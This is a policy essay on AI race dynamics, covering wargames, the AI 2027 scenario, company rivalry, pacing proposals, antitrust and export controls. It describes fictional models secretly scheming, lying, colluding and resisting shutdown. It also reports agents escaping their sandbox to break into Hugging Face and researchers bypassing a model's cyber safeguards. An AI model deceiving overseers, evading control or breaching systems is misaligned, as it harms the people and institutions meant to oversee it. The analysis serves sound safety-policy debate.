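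After 43 games and almost 200 hours of play, the facilitators reported that players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. They also found that cybersecurity was often decisive, because a team that couldn't protect its work could lose its lead to a thief, and that sudden crises could change the course of a game. Axios sums up the main lesson as a growing alarm about runaway competition, in which rivals adopt unsafe technology because they fear being overtaken.

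The facilitators reported patterns but did not publish rates, so nobody can estimate from these games how often rivals cooperate or attack. Rates would also depend on the rules. If the designers make theft easy to carry out and hard to detect, players will steal more. The average game lasted between four and five hours and covered years of AI development, so players had minutes for decisions that would take a government weeks. The games are therefore a poor guide to how fast governments respond, though they might be a better guide to what people do when they have little time to think.

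In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises on advanced AI, participants play senior members of the US National Security Council and advise the president. In one scenario, Robot Insurgency (2025), a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks hits the United States, and the players have to respond before they know whether a foreign state, a smaller group or an AI system acting alone is responsible.

RAND's designers write the attack and the foreign moves in advance. No one plays a rival who could accept an offer or break a promise, so this format cannot measure how often rivals cooperate. Robot Insurgency does test how officials respond when they don't know who attacked, whereas each player in the race experiment knows exactly what the other has done. That uncertainty matters because a threat that might deter a foreign government is useless against an AI system that nobody controls.

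### Theft, threats and failed talks in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The story splits into two endings. Its events are evidence of what its writers found plausible after their research and exercises.

In January 2027 OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that triples the speed of its research into better algorithms. The company doesn't release it. The public and America's allies know nothing about its full abilities. A few dozen American officials do know about them, as does one rival, China, which has had spies inside the company for years.

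China's leaders have already discussed when to steal a model. They expect to succeed only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. In February they steal Agent-2. The thieves have help from someone with an employee's access. They copy about 4% of the model from each of about 25 servers, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. Russia also tries but fails, because it started too late and infiltrated the wrong places.

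In the scenario, a lead in AI results in theft, attempted sabotage and a show of force within a month. The American president responds to the theft with cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do little immediate damage because China has moved much of its computing power to one heavily protected site and cut it off from outside networks. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan.

By August, AI research is moving at 25 times its normal speed at OpenBrain and 10 times at DeepCent, which is two months behind. The United States tightens its controls on chip exports and asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres. Hawks in Beijing want action against Taiwan, where most American AI chips are made. Chinese diplomats also propose arms control, but the Americans are not interested while they are winning. Similarly, OpenBrain's American competitors ask for rules to slow it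 down only once they can no longer keep up. By then, OpenBrain already has the president's support.

In September OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them, and in October a whistleblower tells the press. A committee of company executives and officials must decide whether to keep using the model while DeepCent is still two months behind.

In the **race ending**, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, not to the company. China, now three months behind and frightened of both American power and uncontrolled AI, offers "unprecedented concessions" for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees. The two countries build enormous arsenals. In 2029 they sign a peace agreement designed by their AI systems, but it is really a bargain between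 the systems themselves. In 2030 the systems' joint successor kills almost everyone.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying, and the company shuts it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English that people can check, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so OpenBrain loses its lead. The president therefore merges the next five American companies into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

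China now fears it will never catch up, asks for a mutual slowdown, and considers going to war if it can't get one. The diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate, but agree on nothing. Neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither is sure inspections would work. American cyberattacks and the precautions they force on DeepCent slow it by 25%, and later by 40%. In February 2028 OpenBrain's AI presents the US president with the options, including a deal, and he chooses to try to win outright. The two countries reach a treaty only in July, after their AI systems negotiate its terms. China's system secretly betrays its government in the process. Both countries then start replacing their chips with ones that can run only AI that obeys the treaty, and they avoid war.

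### Which assumptions separate the endings

If two committee members changed their votes, one ending would become the other. But the slowdown ending also depends on several other assumptions. One is that outside researchers find a method that makes AI trustworthy in about three months. If they had needed a year, DeepCent would probably have overtaken OpenBrain before they finished.

For the slowdown to work in this story, the United States must also be able to regain its lead. After the merger, OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent, when it would otherwise have had twice as much. Since AI systems do all the research on both sides by then, the side with more chips pulls ahead. DeepCent also suspects that its own AI is untrustworthy, but it has far less computing power and cannot pause without falling further behind.

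The scenario also requires that China not attack for more than half a year, although it considers doing so, and that it fail to steal a second model. If its spies had stolen Safer-1 or its successor, the American advantage would have shrunk again, though China would at least have had a safer system.

Human negotiators fail in both endings. The stronger side won't stop, since it is ahead, and the weaker side can't offer it anything it wants more than victory. This pattern follows from the AI Futures Project researchers' view of how politicians think, and they have since published a recommendation in which the two governments do agree in time. They first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them, and then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. They thought the events of 2027 might happen about five times faster or slower than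 in the story.

The scenario assumes that OpenBrain's competitors start three to nine months behind it, which is already a poor match for the present, when Anthropic and OpenAI are close to level. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a sequel from the AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors that are only a month behind.

The closer race makes all three companies less willing to slow down, because one that did would lose to a domestic competitor. China again steals Agent-2. The two trailing companies later merge to overtake OpenBrain, and a leaked memo about Agent-4 hastens the deal. The president then has OpenBrain's model and the merged company's model test each other for hidden disloyalty. The results are ambiguous, but officials conclude that Agent-4 is probably untrustworthy and shut it down. They also begin to consider a pause with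 China, and they fund research on how to verify one.

The country loses less from that shutdown if it has a second model nearly as good as the first, since it does not have to fall back on a much older system. A close race could therefore increase the pressure to cut corners but also make it easier for a government to stop the most dangerous competitor. Readers can't isolate either effect in the sequel, because it changes more than the number of competitors. Agent-4 also fights back, in part by letting Chinese hackers steal it, and the government is somewhat more competent.

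### Where the experiments and exercises agree

An experiment can in principle isolate a cause, because the researcher changes one rule, assigns people at random, and compares the groups. Fernández Domingos and Han changed only the maximum risk and found no effect. An exercise can't isolate a cause, because every session has different players who take the story in different directions. But it can reveal options the organisers had not thought of, and problems that only appear when several organisations act at once, such as a company resisting its own government.

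In both the race experiment and the exercises, rivals tend to answer risky or hostile moves with more of the same. Players who saw an Unsafe move were more likely to choose Unsafe next, the teams in Intelligence Rising found it hard to keep their agreements, and the countries in *AI 2027* respond to theft with sabotage and to sabotage with military deployments. The language models in Payne's crises also tended to respond this way. If this pattern holds, the first visible response to a lead matters a great deal, because later responses will tend to copy it. Restraint might also spread, since players in the race experiment were more likely to choose Safe after a Safe move.

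These four results are not independent of one another, though. *AI 2027* drew on exercises run by its own writers. The designers of Intelligence Rising and the race experiment built their games around a worry about racing, and gave players a prize for coming first. The language models were trained on text that includes decades of writing on arms races. Players might well act more calmly in a game where rivals could earn more by trading than by winning.

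The only reliable counts of players' choices come from a game with two possible moves, while theft, sabotage and threats appear only in exercises where nobody has tallied them. Organisers could fix part of this with little extra work by recording every offer, theft and attack in each session, along with what the players knew at the time.

No one has yet varied how soon rivals learn of each other's progress, the variable that matters most in Fudenberg and Koh's models. The race experiment could be adapted to test this by showing half of the pairs each other's position after every round, as it does now, and showing the other half three rounds late. Some pairs in each half could also send messages or pay to set their rival back. A tabletop exercise could similarly give one group of officials two weeks' warning of a rival's breakthrough and another group six months' warning, with everything else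 the same.

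## How AI companies have responded to each other since 2025

Several times since the start of 2025, a competitor has acted within days of a leading AI company's visible advance. The timing alone doesn't show that the advance prompted the action, because a product released a week after a rival's may have taken months to prepare. Companies' statements about why they acted are better evidence, though companies have reasons to present themselves well.

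### Mythos Preview and access to hacking tools

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that, instead of putting the model on general sale, the company would give access to eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The partners included Google, which builds competing frontier models, but not OpenAI.

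A week later OpenAI opened its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model trained to refuse fewer security requests. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) described this as OpenAI's answer to Mythos.

OpenAI had begun much of its response before Anthropic's announcement. It had started the programme in February, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 April, two days after the announcement, that the company was finalising a security product for a small group of partners. SecurityWeek noted that Fortune had published leaked details of Mythos less than two weeks before the announcement, so OpenAI had up to three weeks between the leak and its own launch. That was perhaps enough time to adapt a model it already had,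 though two days would hardly have been enough to adapt one, test it and find partners. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) gave the company's own forthcoming models as the reason and did not mention Anthropic.

The rivalry is easier to see in how OpenAI presented the programme. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quoted Fouad Matin, a security researcher at the company, as saying that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. This seems to be a clear reference to Anthropic's hand-picked list.

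Both companies then widened access. OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 organisations would join Anthropic's original 50 or so. In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals who qualify, which brought its approach much closer to OpenAI's. Competition may have influenced this change, but Anthropic also had other reasons to widen access. It had said in April that it wanted to release such models widely once its safeguards improved, and by June its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

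OpenAI released a more permissive version of a model it already had, which matched Anthropic's offer to defenders but not the capability of Mythos. The dates above don't show that OpenAI brought forward its next big push, which is the danger described in Ding's model of safety warnings.

On 17 January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that o3-mini, a small reasoning model, would ship in about two weeks. DeepSeek released R1 three days later, and OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January. Because OpenAI had already announced the release, its timing is weak evidence of a reaction to R1. Altman's post of 27 January, in which he praised R1 and promised to "pull up some releases", is better evidence.

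### A rumour and 88 hours

OpenAI itself named the trigger in its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that such a flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it, and a version verified by the proof checker Lean.

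Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems using several AI models, including OpenAI's. The two efforts met in early September.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge make their breakthrough |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears that someone has solved two Millennium Prize problems, and sets its agents to work on all the open ones |
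| 5 September | The agents solve Navier–Stokes, 88 hours after the first of them started |
| 6 September | Lean verification is complete, and OpenAI contacts Buckmaster and Alpöge |
| 7 September | Buckmaster publishes the pair's results and a complaint about OpenAI |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof |

OpenAI said it started because of the rumours and the sudden improvement in its new model. It would probably have tried the model on famous problems eventually, so the rumours explain the timing better than the attempt itself. OpenAI also chose to focus on Navier–Stokes partly because of its own results. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's viscosity, and the company then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes.

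The rumour was wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a version of the Euler problem, which carries no Millennium Prize, and Buckmaster said their work was a personal collaboration, not an Anthropic project. OpenAI therefore responded to an exaggerated lead that did not belong to a competing company.

OpenAI could respond this fast because its researchers were AI agents. The group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents working at once, and no company could have hired that many people in four days. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the agents' output on all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model at the time. About $6.5 million of that was for Navier–Stokes. The agents ran on an internal model, which may cost more or less to run. Training a better model still takes months,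 but a company that already has one can now switch it to a rival's problem within hours.

Willison also compares the episode to computer security, where a rumour of an unpatched flaw is enough for someone to send agents looking for it. Similarly, a rival that hears rumours of a solution to a problem knows where its money is likely to be well spent, even if it hears nothing about the method.

Whether OpenAI had more than a rumour is disputed. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported Buckmaster's allegation that the company had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Sebastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied that the pair's work had influenced the company. The final proof uses a similar method, but this is weak evidence of copying because Quanta Magazine found that both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego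 Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI said that it had not looked at the pair's data. It could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, but considered this unlikely.

The evidence that a rumour set the date is strong, because OpenAI volunteered this during an argument about credit, when calling the timing a coincidence would have been more convenient. The evidence for copying is much weaker. The pressure also affected Buckmaster and Alpöge, who then rushed out their own papers before making them readable.

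### Promises to slow down if others do

Meanwhile, the same companies were saying they would rather go slower. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to join. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) records his reply as "I think so." He added that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as they approached AGI. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports a weaker statement from Amodei, who agreed with Hassabis that a somewhat slower pace would be better for the world.

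A company gives up nothing by making this kind of promise until someone tests the condition. Such promises may still be useful, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model two firms can stop together only if each thinks the other is reasonably likely to be willing. But Hassabis's answer doesn't show whether he wants a pause, since a leader who only wanted to sound responsible would have given the same one.

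The employees who signed the July letter on pacing asked the US government for help, which suggests they did not expect their employers to manage it alone. In the Institute for Progress's reply, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues supported preparing for limits but were unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harm. By some optimistic counts, they wrote, barely 50 people in the world work on verifying how others use AI chips. They warned that without better tools, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing", presumably because inspectors who can't tell dangerous research from harmless work would have to stop both.

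OpenAI paused some of its work in August after its agents escaped from the environment it had built for them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that the pause covered parts of OpenAI's frontier development. The pause cannot have been both broad and long, because by 28 August OpenAI was training the model that would solve Navier–Stokes, and on 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra.

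A company's warnings and actions can diverge, as OpenAI's did that week. On 6 September Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". Two days later OpenAI announced a proof by a model that it called significantly more capable than Astra. Both statements may have been sincere, since Pachocki had written that the present speed could not last and had not claimed that OpenAI had already slowed down.

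### *We Must Pace the Frontier*

Amodei made a fuller proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He asked every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own.

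His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including on how to verify it.

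Anthropic committed only to the first step. This extended an existing arrangement, as METR's staff had already been working inside the company for a month. But the other steps depend on it, because a competitor has little reason to slow down if nobody can confirm that Anthropic has done so.

*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) collected the replies. Within hours, Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) lists Hassabis among those who agreed. President Trump rejected the idea as a gift to China and on 14 September called it a "sick conspiracy". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already argued that the United States could not pause because China would not.

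Amodei shares part of that worry. He thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He believes "an extra year or two" for alignment research would greatly reduce the danger, but Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag at seven months. Withheld American models may add a few months to that. The second step could then provide perhaps half a year to a year, and only by using up the whole lead. Anything longer would require China's agreement or a larger lead.

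Bauschard objects that Amodei never says what the lead should be in. A country could have the best model while its rival has more factory robots and better drones. He also warns that an overwhelming American advantage might make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, which is the motive for preventive attack that Fearon and Powell described. If he is right, widening the lead to gain time for safety would increase the danger from rivals.

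### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic took its next step alone. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research.

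The six-week training delay may have little effect. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of its length. Continued smaller-scale research presumably explains part of this, because Anthropic's existing models can keep improving its methods during the wait, and the postponed run can use whatever they find. The estimate depends on a model of how AI research speeds up, about which forecasters know little, but even if the true figure is five times as large, the delay postpones those capabilities by only about two weeks.

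The value of Anthropic's delay probably lies more in how competitors interpret it than in the time gained, though two weeks could matter a good deal to people who have to decide something in that time. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm stops first only if it expects the other to notice and follow. Anthropic's competitors cannot easily notice, because its internal models have typically been two to four months ahead of its public ones. Anyone watching its releases would not be able to detect a six-week delay until well into 2027, if at all. Competitors have to trust the word of Amodei or of evaluators inside the company.

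The halt to general releases is much easier to see, but Anthropic's deployment lag grows if it keeps using new models internally. The halt, which is meant to prevent misuse, could therefore make competitors more anxious.

### What antitrust law allows

None of these steps set a joint limit on the speed of development. Anthropic postponed its own training run, and OpenAI paused parts of its own work. Altman pledged to copy another company's commitment on evaluators, although the White House accord later that month added a joint promise of outside audits. The statements at Davos and Musk's three-word statement contained no commitments. The companies came closest to working together in Glasswing, in which Google used a competitor's model, but that project was about repairing software.

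Competition law is one reason for this. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce. If AI companies agreed to train models more slowly, their customers would have to use worse products for longer. Good motives would probably not protect the companies in court. In 1978, a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The court rejected this defence, holding that a restraint on competition cannot be justified by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

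The law lets a company slow down alone, even if it hopes that competitors will notice and do the same. It also lets companies jointly ask the government to regulate them. Anthropic could therefore postpone its training run by six weeks, but it would have taken a serious legal risk by first agreeing with OpenAI that both would postpone.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). To win, they will have to show that the companies agreed on something, since similar behaviour alone is not enough. Altman's "we will do the same" looks a little like acceptance of an offer, but he was agreeing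 to evaluators, who do not by themselves reduce anyone's output. The subscribers may also struggle to show that they lost anything while new models kept appearing. However, successful antitrust plaintiffs receive three times their damages, so even a weak case can make lawyers tell executives to stop talking.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right. Companies can adopt evaluators or publish safety research without a waiver, but the limits on the rate of progress in Amodei's second step carry the most legal risk. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

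In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance, by letter, that it does not intend to challenge a plan. But the letter does not bind private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers, and only Congress could remove the risk that they sue.

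Antitrust guidance usually takes months, but it can be faster if officials prepare for it. In March 2020, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer questions about joint pandemic projects within seven days. A similar procedure for AI safety would be fast enough for a two-week emergency. Without one, the companies best placed to agree on a short pause would not learn in time whether they were allowed to discuss it.

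### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Antitrust law is based on the suspicion that competitors who agree to hold back are usually protecting themselves, and several critics think the same of pacing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it. Karpf questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Trent writes more bluntly that the word "frontier" in Amodei's essay "functions like a moat".

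A rule that held every company to the same rate of improvement would keep the companies in their current order. Amodei presented a similar effect as a benefit, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work and let them keep their commercial advantage. Companies also don't always lobby for what they say they want. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

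The usual reply is that small companies would be exempt. Lawfare found that Amodei had repeatedly argued for lighter rules for young companies that do not work at the frontier. If a limit applied only at the frontier, these companies could keep catching up while the leaders waited. Fist and colleagues go further and would reject any policy likely to concentrate power in a few companies or put more cautious companies at a disadvantage.

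This answers the complaint on behalf of start-ups better than the one on behalf of close competitors. A company a few months behind the leader is big enough to fall under the rule and would lose its chance to overtake. Close competitors also have the most reason to doubt the leader's motives, and pacing depends most on their cooperation.

Anthropic's delay in November is harder to explain as self-protection, because it bound no other company and gave OpenAI at least six weeks to gain ground. A cynic could answer that Anthropic is about to sell shares and gets a good deal of favourable publicity from a delay that may do it very little harm. A longer delay, or one that Anthropic maintained after a competitor had visibly overtaken it, would be more convincing evidence that the company wasn't acting out of self-interest.

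## Export controls and other economic restrictions

Amodei's plan would let American companies slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, so anyone who wants more time for safety work has a reason to lengthen that lead. The US government's main tool for this is export controls, which are legal limits on selling or supplying goods, software or services abroad. Since 2022 it has used them to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers. In June 2026 it also applied them to Anthropic, three days after the company released its newest models. China has responded with export controls on minerals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need.

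### What a government can withhold

An AI developer depends on several inputs, and different countries and companies control each of them. The timescales in the table are rough estimates.

| Input | Who can cut it off | How soon a developer feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The United States, whose companies design most of them; Taiwan and South Korea, which make the chips and their memory | Months, as the chips it was counting on fail to arrive |
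| Chipmaking tools | The Netherlands, Japan and the United States | Years for new factories; months for existing ones that need parts and servicing |
| Rented computing power | The data centre's operator, or a government with power over the operator or its chips | Minutes or hours |
| Access to another developer's models | That developer, or its government | Minutes or hours |
| Rare earths, gallium, germanium and similar minerals | China, which refines most of them | Weeks or months for manufacturers; longer for the developers who buy their products |

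Washington has concentrated on chips because it can control them. Egan (2025) explains in *Global Compute and National Security* that chips are physical goods with a narrow, specialised supply chain, whereas algorithms and know-how can spread through conversations at parties.

An embargo does not remove the chips a developer has already installed. Suppose a developer's stock of computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, and an embargo then stops all deliveries. After two weeks, the developer has 5% less computing power than it would otherwise have had. The shortfall grows to 50% after six months and 75% after a year. An embargo can therefore shape a contest that lasts years but can hardly affect one that rivals expect to end in two weeks.

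Companies that rent out computing power can cut off a customer within a day, but a rival can use this only against developers that rent from a company it can influence. Chinese companies rent American chips in Southeast Asia, while the leading American developers run most of their work in the United States. If an American company suddenly pulled ahead, China could not shut down its data centres, but it could withhold minerals from the company's suppliers, which would take longer to have an effect.

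### American chip controls since 2022

The United States began restricting China's access to chipmaking equipment in 2019. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration went much further and stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the 2022 restrictions a landmark in relations between the two countries.

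The first rules had gaps. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, officials relied too heavily on the speed of connections between chips, which manufacturers could easily reduce, and underestimated what a developer could do with many weaker chips. Nvidia designed the H800 for China with slower connections, and DeepSeek later trained V3 on it. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from China's SMIC, although the controls were supposed to hold the country's chipmakers at 14 to 16 nanometres.

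In October 2023 the United States banned exports of the H800 chip and restricted exports of more kinds of chipmaking equipment. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* records that the United States also extended the equipment rules to 21 other countries under an American arms embargo. In December 2024 it added another 140 companies and organisations, most of them Chinese, to its trade blacklist.

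In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. That decision accidentally made it easier for Chinese companies to buy chips through units abroad, and the Commerce Department did not close the gap until 31 May 2026. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped in the meantime. Even after the change, genuine data-centre operators were "not required to cease the ongoing use" of chips they already had, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

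The same uncertainty was evident in January 2026. On 12 January, the House of Representatives voted to let the government regulate remote access to controlled chips. Three days later, the Commerce Department made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes.

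The bill stalled in the Senate, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, acted without it. Its rule of 19 November 2026 restricts exports of the chips rather than remote access to them. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will divert the chips.

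"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 or H800 chips, a little over a third of the number DeepSeek used to train V3. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's computing over several sites, because BIS adds up the processing performance of data centres that work as one.

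Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. They could disconnect these customers in an afternoon, but the grace period gives a Chinese developer time to finish a training run or look for chips elsewhere.

### Signs of an effect

The controls have left China short of computing power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for stricter controls, cites a projection, based on company plans, that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that American developers would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if the United States tightened its restrictions. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, but some of them agree about the shortage. Egan quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that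 money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

The lead this shortage should produce depends partly on how fast the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls. Egan reports that it halves about every eight months. At that rate, a country with an eleventh of America's computing power would need about 28 months to train what American developers can train today, or about 17 months if its own computing power doubled every year. Anthropic thinks that stricter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which fits this crude calculation. The calculation assumes that both countries put the same share of their chips into their largest training runs.

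Epoch AI measured a much shorter average, seven months, and leaks in the controls probably explain part of the difference. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia, which the controls didn't cover at the time. Distillation also lets a developer get more from the chips it has.

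The November rule targets the Southeast Asian route, and early reports suggest that it could slow Chinese AI development. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the company cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese company, Z.AI, missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed American companies' defences against distillation for part of the delay and said the new rule could push the release into 2027.

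These accounts come from unnamed people, and Moonshot's is a forecast about a complete cut-off that has not happened. Doubling the time between releases would put Moonshot only three months further behind on average if each new model still came equally close to the frontier on release, because its newest model would be on average six months old instead of three. The gap would be larger if its models were also weaker on release, which they might be. Z.AI has already adapted. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on a model of 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large.

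The Business Times reported that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 fell 7% from $7.72 an hour between the end of October and 24 November, while Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Many things affect such prices, but the search for new customers matters because it could widen the gap in computing power between the two countries. A chip that a Chinese company can no longer rent does not stay idle for long, and if an American developer rents it instead, the rule adds to American computing power as well as reducing China's.

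### The June 2026 controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners in Project Glasswing could use it for defence.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), public reports described an American company taking its concerns to senior officials.

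On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

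The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Officials had often used such letters to stop particular sales of chip equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found no precedent for one this broad. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. One customer, with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

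On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again and exempted foreign staff at those organisations and at Anthropic. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. At the same time, and perhaps in exchange, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious attempts to bypass safeguards, and computing power for government research (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but refused harmless requests more often. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

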